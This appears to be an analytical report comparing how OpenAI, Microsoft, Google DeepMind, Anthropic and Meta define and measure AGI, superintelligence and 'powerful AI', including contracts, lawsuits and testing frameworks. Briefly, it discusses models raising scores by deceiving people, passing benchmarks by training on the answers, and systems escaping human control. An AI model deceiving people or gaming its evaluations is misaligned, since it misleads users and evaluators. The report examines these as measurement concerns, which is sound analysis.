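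Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause had ended, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. This is an inference, though Brockman's remark in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract supports it. The announcement does not cover Microsoft's rights to research methods, which had depended on the panel.

The companies seem to have made the change for commercial reasons, not because of technical progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, traces it to OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared might breach their contract. OpenAI got the freedom to sell through any cloud provider, and Microsoft got payments that a declaration of AGI could not stop. The companies replaced the AGI test with dates and a cap, which anyone with the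 contract and the accounts can check. Under the published terms, neither side would gain or lose money from the timing of a declaration, so when OpenAI's executives began talking about an "AGI era" four months later, they did not risk a dispute over Microsoft's licence.

### Musk's lawsuit

On 29 February 2024, Musk, who owned a competing AI company, xAI, asked a court in San Francisco to rule that GPT-4 "constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and was therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He wanted the same ruling for Q*, a system that OpenAI was reportedly developing. His complaint argued that OpenAI had broken a founding agreement to develop AGI for humanity and not for private profit. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Microsoft had already built it into its Office software, so a ruling for Musk would have threatened a major product.

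The evidence in the complaint was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam and the 99th on a verbal reasoning test for graduate school applicants, and got 77% on an exam for advanced sommeliers. Musk's lawyers also quoted Microsoft researchers who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. None of this would satisfy the definition in the 2019 contract, because exams are not paid work and an incomplete version of AGI is arguably not AGI. The complaint claimed that GPT-4 was better than humans at "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", but the contract required it to be better at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's later GDPval results make the claim look weaker still, since even the newer GPT-4o rarely beat professionals.

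Musk's lawyers had a better argument about who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. Most of the directors then left, and Microsoft gained an observer seat on the board. The complaint alleged that Altman and Microsoft had picked the new directors, who would have "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI so that Microsoft could keep its licence. It compared AGI to "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, which is always a day away. Microsoft reportedly feared the opposite, that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon. Which worry was more reasonable depended on who really controlled the board, and the definition was vague enough for the board to justify either decision.

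Whether GPT-4 counted as AGI had become a less important question by the time the case reached trial in federal court. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) accused OpenAI of "fast becoming a fully for-profit subsidiary of Microsoft", a claim that a court could consider without deciding what AGI was. In its filing, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", omitting the charter's conditions about work and autonomy.

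AGI still came up at the trial, mainly as something people wanted to control. Musk testified that the founders had discussed a for-profit arm that would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Verge's list of exhibits includes a 2017 email in which Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". It also includes a 2023 text in which Musk worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

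On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Because Musk had missed a three-year deadline, the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026) or whether Microsoft had helped it do so (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict therefore left open whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but DW reported that the judge thought an appeal might be difficult because the missed deadline was a question of fact.

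## How does Google DeepMind define and measure AGI?

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have mostly treated AGI as a measurement problem. In 2023 and 2026 they published frameworks for grading AI systems against people, and each framework uses a different comparison group. The laboratory's leaders use their own definitions when they forecast AGI.

### The Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them:

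- Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. It does not have to be conscious or think like a person.
- Measure both generality and performance.
- Include cognitive tasks, and metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but do not require physical ones.
- Count what a system can do in a test, even if nobody has deployed it.
- Choose tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically.
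- Define stages along the way instead of a single finish line.

OpenAI's charter does badly on the fourth principle. Morris and colleagues worry that a definition based on economic value requires deployment, because the law or public opinion might stop a system from generating that value even if it could do the work. They also infer from OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 that the company did not mean the charter to cover physical work.

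"Levels of AGI" proposes a grid with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. A system is narrow if it does one task or a clearly limited set of tasks, and general if it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
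| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
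| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A system at the 90th percentile outperforms 90% of the comparison group. From Level 2 upwards, that group is adults who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The group therefore changes with the task. A system might have to match the median programmer at programming, the median translator at translation and the median accountant at accounts, and hardly anyone has all three skills. A Level 2 general system would have a wider range of skills than any person, though it would be only average at each task.

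Morris and colleagues think Level 2 best fits many earlier definitions of AGI. They put OpenAI's definition at Level 4, which requires a system to outperform 99% of skilled humans. That seems stricter than OpenAI's charter, which only requires a system to outperform humans.

Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so their overall rating was Emerging. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another DeepMind paper, lists AI results from 2026 that include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Few skilled adults could produce such a proof, but even spectacular results in mathematics would not settle a system's general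 level, which depends on most tasks.

The ratings are also approximate, and the one for DALL-E 2 shows how easily a system can be compared with the wrong group of people. Morris and colleagues rated it Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, although it often gave hands the wrong number of fingers. Their own rule would compare it only with people who can draw. They add that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, since many users could not write instructions good enough to get the best results.

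Placing systems at levels reliably would require a standard set of tasks, which Morris and colleagues did not propose. They left open which tasks to include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. Their descriptions of the required share are not quite consistent. They define each level by performance on "most tasks" and would accept a system that passed "the majority" of a future benchmark, but they also expect the required percentage to be very high, though probably below 100%. A system that passed 60% of the tasks would meet the first two descriptions but not the third.

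Google DeepMind's researchers expect it to be easier to show that a system falls short than that it qualifies, because a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot. Nobody can list every task in advance, so the researchers want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks.

### A separate scale for autonomy

OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of AGI. Morris and colleagues treat it separately, because people choose how much independence to give a system and may sensibly choose less than it could handle. They describe six levels:

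- **Level 0, no AI:** a person does everything.
- **Level 1, tool:** a person controls the task and hands over minor parts, for example to a grammar checker.
- **Level 2, consultant:** the AI does substantial work when someone asks, such as summarising a set of documents.
- **Level 3, collaborator:** the person and the AI work as equals and settle goals together.
- **Level 4, expert:** the AI leads, while the person gives guidance or does some of the sub-tasks.
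- **Level 5, agent:** the AI is fully autonomous.

More capable systems can work with more autonomy. Morris and colleagues thought that Level 4 autonomy would probably need Expert AGI, and that Level 5 would need Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. But they allowed that a system with uneven abilities could have more autonomy in the tasks it does best. Programming seems to be one of these tasks. Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. People couldn't have closely directed the writing of that much code in that time, so they must have mostly guided and checked the work.

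Rating capability and autonomy on separate scales also helps distinguish their risks. People may trust a very capable system too much even if it only answers questions, while a fully autonomous one could pursue the wrong goals without anyone noticing in time. Morris and colleagues lean towards including dangerous abilities, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, in an AGI benchmark if testers keep the system isolated, but they concede that a public test would help malicious people train systems for those abilities. DeepMind now tracks dangerous abilities with its own capability thresholds, separately from any definition of AGI.

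### Ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the 2023 paper, tried to supply the missing measurements in March 2026. They started from psychology and neuroscience instead of from a list of jobs or school subjects, and divided human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- **Perception:** taking in and interpreting images, sounds and text.
- **Generation:** producing text, speech, movements or actions on a computer.
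- **Attention:** focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions.
- **Learning:** gaining knowledge or skills through experience, study or instruction.
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time, and dropping what is out of date.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** knowing one's own limits, judging how likely one is to be right, and noticing mistakes.
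- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting habitual responses and switching between tasks.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. To solve a problem, for instance, a system has to understand it, recall relevant knowledge, and then make a plan and carry it out.

As in 2023, only results matter, and a system can use any mechanism. Burnell and colleagues call the list a starting point, since some human abilities may turn out not to matter for AI and some AI abilities have no human equivalent. Language models, for example, receive text directly, without having to see it, and the proposed standard is that AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. The list also counts deception and persuasion as social skills, which is awkward because a model could raise its score for social cognition by getting better at deceiving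 people.

### The three-stage protocol

In the first stage, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability as far as possible, so that a low score identifies the weakness. The tasks should be private, because a model trained on the answers could pass without having the ability. They should include both easy and difficult tasks for people, in several formats, because the quirks of a single format can artificially raise or lower scores.

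In the second stage, a large group of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). They want a broad sample because human ability varies so much. They exclude children and people with less schooling because real-world tasks often need abilities that develop fully only in adulthood and that formal education improves.

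In the third stage, the testers build a cognitive profile by calculating, for each faculty, what percentage of the human sample the system outscored. The simplest way to score a faculty is to combine the results of all its tasks, but Burnell and colleagues suggest that a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question might work better. They want every score to include a range of uncertainty, because the tasks may be poor, measure the wrong thing, or give different results when repeated.

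Suppose that testers compare an invented system with 1,000 adults and get these results:

| Faculty | Adults outscored | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 580 | 530–630 |
| Generation | 910 | 880–940 |
| Attention | 660 | 600–720 |
| Learning | 310 | 240–380 |
| Memory | 880 | 850–910 |
| Reasoning | 940 | 920–960 |
| Metacognition | 550 | 450–650 |
| Executive functions | 620 | 560–680 |
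| Problem solving | 900 | 870–930 |
| Social cognition | 710 | 650–770 |

The system is above the human median, 500, on nine faculties and below it on learning. Its average is 706, so a single overall score would make it look well above the typical adult. The profile also shows its significant weakness in learning, which would probably make it struggle with some real work. For example, it might have thorough accounting knowledge but fail to pick up one company's unusual filing rules after several corrections. The likely range for its metacognition score includes 500, so the testers could be confident that it is above the median on only eight of the nine faculties.

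To improve the system's profile, a developer would have to work on learning. Raising reasoning from 940 to 990 would leave the system below the median on learning, while raising learning from 310 to 560 would probably put it above the median on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues would then describe it as matching the cognitive abilities of at least half the sample. They also describe a stronger profile, at the 99th percentile on every faculty, but they would still want further scrutiny because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability. They do not label any of these profiles AGI. They think a system that lags on one faculty clearly lacks human generality, but they do not claim that a system that lags on none has it.

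### Two baselines, two verdicts

The two papers' baselines can produce opposite results for the same ability. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 adults can program, and all of them outscore the other 950 on a programming test. A system that beats the 950 and 10 of the programmers has outscored 960 people, which puts it at the 96th percentile on the 2026 baseline. On the 2023 baseline, testers would compare it only with the 50 programmers, so it is at the 20th percentile and has not reached Level 2.

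Programming would be only a small part of a faculty score, but the same thing would happen with law, medicine or any other specialist skill. It would not happen with recognising objects or following a conversation, because almost every adult can do those, so the two groups are nearly the same. The newer baseline is therefore much easier to beat than the older one in skilled work, and about as hard to beat elsewhere.

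The newer paper is stricter about breadth. Morris and colleagues require a given level of performance on most tasks, while Burnell and colleagues treat a weakness in any one of the ten faculties as a failure to match human generality. The invented system might qualify as Competent AGI under the 2023 definition if it beat the median skilled adult on enough tasks, unless testers decided to require the ability to learn.

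Skilled adults are the better baseline for an employer who would be replacing a specialist. A representative sample is more useful for finding out whether a system has roughly an ordinary adult's range of abilities, and testers can recruit one group instead of a new one for each skill. But such a sample contains few experts, and the 99th percentile of 1,000 people depends on the top 10 scores.

### What the tests could not yet measure

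Burnell and colleagues said that the tests available in March 2026 were not enough to build a reliable profile, and the three profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems. They found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks were public, so models might have trained on the answers. Burnell and colleagues also thought that earlier efforts to measure progress towards AGI, including a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, covered too little of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. DeepMind was working with academic researchers on private tests to fill the gaps.

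Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, which makes some tests harder to write. If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of how well it searches. They would give people the same tools, which makes the comparison fair, but the test would still not measure memory, because a person with a search engine does not have to remember anything either. They offer no general rule and want testers to consider the problem for each test.

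It is also unclear how well a profile would predict performance at work. Burnell and colleagues expect on theoretical grounds that a system with poor planning would struggle with long projects, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate such links. They recommend also testing a system on the actual job before deploying it. A profile omits a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks. They leave speed as a separate measurement, so a system that took six hours to book a flight could still have an excellent profile.

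### Minimal AGI and the Einstein test

Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist and a co-author of both frameworks, uses simpler terms in his forecasts. By "minimal AGI" he means a system that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. "Full AGI" would cover everything the human mind can do, including the achievements of exceptional people. In Google DeepMind's December podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI within a decade. He regarded the systems of the time as uneven, superhuman in language and knowledge but fragile in reasoning, visual understanding and continual learning (learning new things after training and retaining them).

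Legg has since become more confident. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that on 25 November 2026, about 13 months before the deadline, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. The word "typically" gives some idea of the human standard but doesn't specify the tasks or the pass mark. A profile above the median on all ten faculties would be a natural way to judge his forecast, if the missing tests existed by 2028.

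Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, has a stricter standard. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, so high scores on narrow tests are not enough. In October 2026 he expected such a system within two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029. Earlier in the year he had reportedly expected it in three to five years.

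Hassabis's definition is close to Legg's definition of full AGI. Their forecasts are compatible, since Legg's "within a decade" includes 2029, but Legg allowed up to six years more for what sounds like the same achievement.

Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein test". Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could independently derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The system could not have memorised the answer, and physicists could check its equations. The test would assess whether a system can find a new way of thinking about the world, which most benchmarks hardly test because they consist of questions that somebody has already posed.

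As a definition of AGI, though, the test has several problems:

- **Hints matter.** A researcher who asks the system to reconcile gravity with special relativity has already chosen the problem for it. Einstein had also worked out by 1911 that gravity should bend light, so the training material would contain part of the route.
- **The test applies to a training method, not a product.** Existing models know about general relativity, so a developer would have to train a new one on far less text. If that model failed, the cause might be the shortage of text.
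- **The human baseline is one person.** Almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed to find the theory, and they were all generally intelligent. A system could also pass and still be hopeless at negotiating or at noticing its own mistakes.

The test seems better suited to showing whether AI can make a fundamental discovery than whether it is general. Hassabis may care more about discovery, since he wants to apply AGI to physics first.

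Some of his colleagues doubt that current methods could produce this kind of discovery. Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of Genewein and colleagues' paper, describes an "abstraction barrier" proposed by co-author Alexander Lerchner. Lerchner argues that today's models learn from concepts people have already formed, and that they recombine these concepts well but have no mechanism for discovering new ones from raw observations. A modern model trained on science from before Newton would therefore struggle to derive general relativity, even with as much data as models have now.

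Lerchner's example is harder than Hassabis's test, because a system with a 1911 cut-off would start with Newton's physics and special relativity. Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier as a possible obstacle between AGI and superintelligence, so a system could be AGI without overcoming it. Hassabis, by contrast, would make an easier version of the same feat a test for AGI itself.

### Superintelligence and societies of agents

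In September 2026, researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started the DeepMind Institute, a website for essays about a world with AGI. Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika of Google wrote the introduction. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the laboratory's message as "AGI is close". According to the institute's disclaimer, the essays are conversation starters and not Google's official view, so the definitions in them are their authors' own.

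*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), one of the essays, presents general intelligence as a continuum that runs through AGI to superintelligence. The longer paper by Genewein and colleagues places the far end at "Universal AI", an ideal agent that would get the best possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula. Nobody can build it, but it gives the scale a theoretical maximum. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of the paper, AGI is about as intelligent as one person and reaches the human median on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, in almost every field.

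This is a far higher standard for superintelligence than the one in Levels of AGI, although Legg co-authored both papers. In Levels of AGI, a system only has to outperform every individual. Morris and colleagues would call a system superintelligent if it were better than any chemist at every task in chemistry, and equally good in other fields, even if it could work on only one project at a time. Such a system might still discover fewer drugs in ten years than a large pharmaceutical company, in which case Genewein and colleagues would not call it superintelligent.

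Copying could close much of that gap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.5 times a year, that spending on computing grows 2.5 times, and that better algorithms make each unit of computing go three times as far. Together, these increase effective computing power about 11 times a year, which they round down to 10. After ten years at that rate, developers could run about 10 billion copies for every AI running today. They stress that each estimate is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound. If the trend held for even five years, a developer with one AGI could soon assemble an organisation of them. Genewein and colleagues list such collectives as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with larger models, new technical approaches and AI that improves AI.

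Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, another of the institute's essays, that AGI itself may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model can. The group could then be AGI even if none of its members is. Genewein and colleagues consider a later stage, in which the members are already AGI and the group may become superintelligent.

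A tester would then have to decide what to compare the group with. Burnell and colleagues would score whole systems, including ones that call on other AI systems, so a society of agents could in principle have a cognitive profile. But their baseline is an individual adult, and a thousand cooperating agents should beat one person at many things, as a company does. The same group might fail if compared with a company. Bratton and colleagues' idea also makes it harder to say when AGI arrived, because reorganising a group can give it new abilities without a new model.

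People at Google would judge the hypothetical system with the weak learning score very differently. Morris and colleagues report that Agüera y Arcas and a co-author already counted the leading language models of mid-2023 as AGI, so he would presumably count this system too. It might meet the standard in *From AGI to ASI*, which requires median human performance on most cognitive tasks, not all. Legg could reasonably deny that it was even minimal AGI, since people can typically learn a new routine at work. Hassabis would reject it, and even if its developers fixed the learning problem, he would probably still reject it until it could also do what Einstein did.

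## What do Anthropic and other developers say they are building?

Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI and defines it by six properties. Microsoft and Meta say they are building particular kinds of superintelligence, while xAI and the leading Chinese developers mostly state broad ambitions.

### Powerful AI

Amodei introduced the term "powerful AI" in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about how much good AI could do within 5–10 years. In a passage that the website Brothers Judd reproduces, he wrote that "the 5-10 year clock starts counting" when powerful AI arrives. He disliked the term "AGI", which he called imprecise and said had "gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei* also quotes the alternative he offered, "Expert-Level Science and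 Engineering".

He repeated the definition word for word in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei). A powerful AI may consist of several interacting models, and it has these properties:

1. **Intelligence.** It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
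2. **Interfaces.** It can use everything available to a person working remotely, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It does so with more skill than the most capable humans in the world.
3. **Autonomy.** It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary, like a smart employee.
4. **Physical reach.** It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
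5. **Copies and speed.** The resources used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10–100 times human speed.
6. **Cooperation.** The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people would.

Amodei's summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei's list is more precise than "AGI", but critics still link it to science fiction and marketing. Arena Magazine argues that hardly anyone outside the AI community associates AGI with science fiction, but that Amodei's definition will sound very much like science fiction to those outsiders. The AI Now Institute, which criticises AGI as a marketing term, includes his "geniuses" among the imagery that AI companies use to sell the idea. Readers also disagree about whether powerful AI is closer to AGI or superintelligence. EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024) considers it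 quite similar to AGI, while Lockwood, who collects AI forecasts, lists Amodei's prediction as one about superintelligence. Lockwood's reading seems closer to the text, because a system that outdoes the best humans at everything they do on a computer is well beyond the human level in most definitions of AGI.

### Which of the six properties could anyone test?

Physical reach is the easiest to test, because someone could connect the system to a laboratory robot and see whether it completes an experiment. Most of the interfaces can also be checked, for example by seeing whether the system accepts video.

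Autonomy can be tested once someone specifies whether "weeks" means a person's working time or the system's. Amodei doesn't specify this, or how often the system must succeed. At 10 times human speed, the system would finish a person's 40-hour week in 4 hours, and at 100 times, in 24 minutes. If "weeks" means the system's own working time, one week at 100 times human speed could contain nearly two years of human work.

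Anthropic could measure copies and speed from its own records, though outsiders would need access to its computers. The number of copies depends partly on the size of the data centre. If a developer trained the same model with a tenth of the machines, it would have only a tenth as many to run copies on, so greater efficiency could make the model fail this criterion. The speed is also imprecise. Later in the 2026 essay, Amodei writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, and then that they would take ten cognitive actions for each of ours.

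Intelligence is harder to test because the human baseline is hard to establish. There is no Nobel Prize in programming, mathematics or engineering, and nobody has given Nobel laureates a common test. A prize also rewards a particular achievement, often decades old, so it doesn't show how well the winner would do on a new problem.

Amodei's examples of proving unsolved theorems, writing software from scratch and writing extremely good novels are more useful. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can verify a proof, and AI has already proved unsolved theorems. Testers can run software, although converting Bun, an existing program, would not count as writing software from scratch. Judgments about whether a novel is extremely good depend on the reader.

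The second property sets the strictest requirement, that the system exceed the most capable humans at all the tasks it can do through a computer. The first property covers only "most relevant fields", so a system that was superb at science but only the second-best video editor in the world would meet the first requirement but not the second. A tester could show that a system fails the second requirement but could never fully show that it passes, because nobody could test every remote task against the best person at it.

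The cooperation Amodei describes could be compared with that of a human organisation working on the same project. But no organisation has millions of people working on one intellectual problem, so there is no human baseline at that scale.

One commentary on the 2026 essay, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, shows how people are likely to use the list. It condenses the properties to five and suggests using them as a checklist. According to the commentary, AI already has the speed in some domains and is well on the way to using digital tools, but intelligence, autonomy over long periods and coordination remain significant obstacles. These are impressions, with no test or pass mark for any of the properties. The commentary also criticises Amodei for omitting robust generalisation, abstraction and world models (internal models of how the world works). That objection is weaker, because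 a system without these abilities would presumably fail at some of the tasks he lists.

### How the definition has shifted

Amodei and Anthropic have restated the idea several times, and some versions are easier to satisfy. In a January 2025 essay on export controls for AI chips, Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026–2027. Being smarter than almost all humans at biology is a much lower standard than being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, since most people have never studied biology beyond school.

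In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. It told the government to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and listed four capabilities instead of the six properties in Amodei's essay, leaving out the millions of copies and their ability to cooperate. It also required intellectual abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners, where Amodei had written "smarter than". A single system that equalled a laureate would therefore meet the description Anthropic gave the government but not the one in the essay.

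Amodei repeated the original list in January 2026. He wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, which Fortune (2026) also reported, but that it might be considerably further out. His main reason for thinking it could be close was that AI had improved smoothly at almost every cognitive skill researchers could measure as developers added computing power and training tasks. He also argued that AI was speeding up its own development by writing much of Anthropic's code.

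In 2024 Amodei had thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026, so his earliest date had moved back by about a year. Both essays allow for a longer wait, so the earlier forecast hasn't necessarily failed. Anthropic's statement to the White House is firmer, and people can check it in early 2027 if they agree on which version of the definition to use.

### Anthropic's securities filing

On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic gives its legal purpose as developing and maintaining "advanced AI" responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. Anthropic filed the statement on 26 October 2026 in order to sell shares to the public. US law makes companies liable for misleading statements in such a filing, so Anthropic had good reason to choose its words more carefully than in an essay. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must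 balance its stated purpose against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of people its conduct affects. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, keeps the same statement of purpose.

Anthropic doesn't state how capable a system must be to count as "advanced AI". This may be an advantage for a legal purpose, because the directors' duty applies to the models Anthropic sells now as well as to anything it builds later, and nobody has to decide when a threshold has been crossed. OpenAI and Microsoft spent years renegotiating a clause that depended on such a decision. But an investor can't use the phrase to tell how close Anthropic is to its goal.

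The body of the filing makes broader claims. Anthropic writes that for the first time "intelligence is something humans can build", and that the ability to reason, decide and create is now "producible at scale and accessible on demand" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). A passage quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* describes the opportunity as the spread of AI through the global economy. These passages describe a process that has already started, whereas powerful AI was supposed to be a point that AI had yet to reach.

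Anthropic warns investors that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Whether a system counts as sufficiently advanced here depends on the harm it could do, which is also how Anthropic sets its capability thresholds.

One of the filing's two more specific ambitions is to develop the best frontier intelligence. Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on doing so, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). "Best" here means better than competitors' models, so Anthropic could succeed with a system far below Amodei's definition, or build powerful AI and still fail because a rival's was better.

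The second is AI that develops better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees "closing the loop" in this way as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and interprets the filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This is one analyst's interpretation, but it is consistent with other evidence. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the filing says that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. In January, Amodei wrote that AI might be one or two years from the point where one generation "autonomously builds the next".

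That would be easier to observe than powerful AI. Anthropic could give a model a fixed amount of computing power and see whether it produces a better successor, without comparing it to Nobel laureates. Anthropic would still have to decide how much human help to allow, since people might choose the training data, approve the experiments or correct a run that had gone wrong.

### Microsoft and Meta

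The October 2025 agreement with OpenAI left Microsoft free to pursue AGI on its own. Nine days later Mustafa Suleyman, who led Microsoft's new superintelligence team, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He described very advanced AI that always works in the service of people, and rejected the idea of a race to AGI. He wanted systems that focus on particular problems and operate within limits, instead of an unbounded, highly autonomous system.

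Suleyman's definition combines a level of ability with a standard of behaviour. A system that outperformed every human and escaped human control would be superintelligent in the ordinary sense, but Suleyman would not call it humanist. A tester would therefore need evidence of how the system behaves in all circumstances, as well as how well it performs. Suleyman's emphasis on particular problems also departs from the usual meaning of superintelligence. Under Google DeepMind's 2023 levels, only general systems can count as "superintelligence", and a superhuman medical program would be classed as narrow.

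Suleyman's most concrete example is medicine. He predicted expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis, and cited a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools, and in a hospital they would have at least the first two. The experiment therefore shows that the system beats an isolated doctor on unusual cases, but it is less clear how much better it is than ordinary medical practice.

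Meta has changed how it describes its goal more than once. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company aimed to build general intelligence, but told The Verge, "I don't have a one-sentence, pithy definition". He considered breadth the important part. By July 2025 Meta's goal was "personal superintelligence", the title of an open letter in which Zuckerberg described AI that helps people pursue their own goals, create things, be better friends and become who they want to be. He expected people to use it mainly through devices such as glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears.

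Zuckerberg contrasted this with companies that want to automate all valuable work from a central system. The difference is mostly about who directs the AI and what they use it for, so the letter gives little indication of how capable the AI has to be. On a call with investors the same day, he defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Taken literally, this would exclude any system over which humans kept even one advantage. But a much weaker assistant could help someone be a better friend, and Meta could plausibly deliver most of what the letter promises without building what Zuckerberg described to investors.

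### Is human intelligence general?

While Zuckerberg was promising general intelligence, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was arguing that there was no such thing. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and left Meta in late 2025, objects to using "general" to mean "human-level" because, he says, humans are highly specialised. He argues that people seem general to themselves because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't handle. He objects to the word and the thinking behind it, but still expects machines to surpass people eventually.

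In December 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but claimed that the brain's architecture can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. People evolved as hunter-gatherers but went on to invent chess and build aircraft. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

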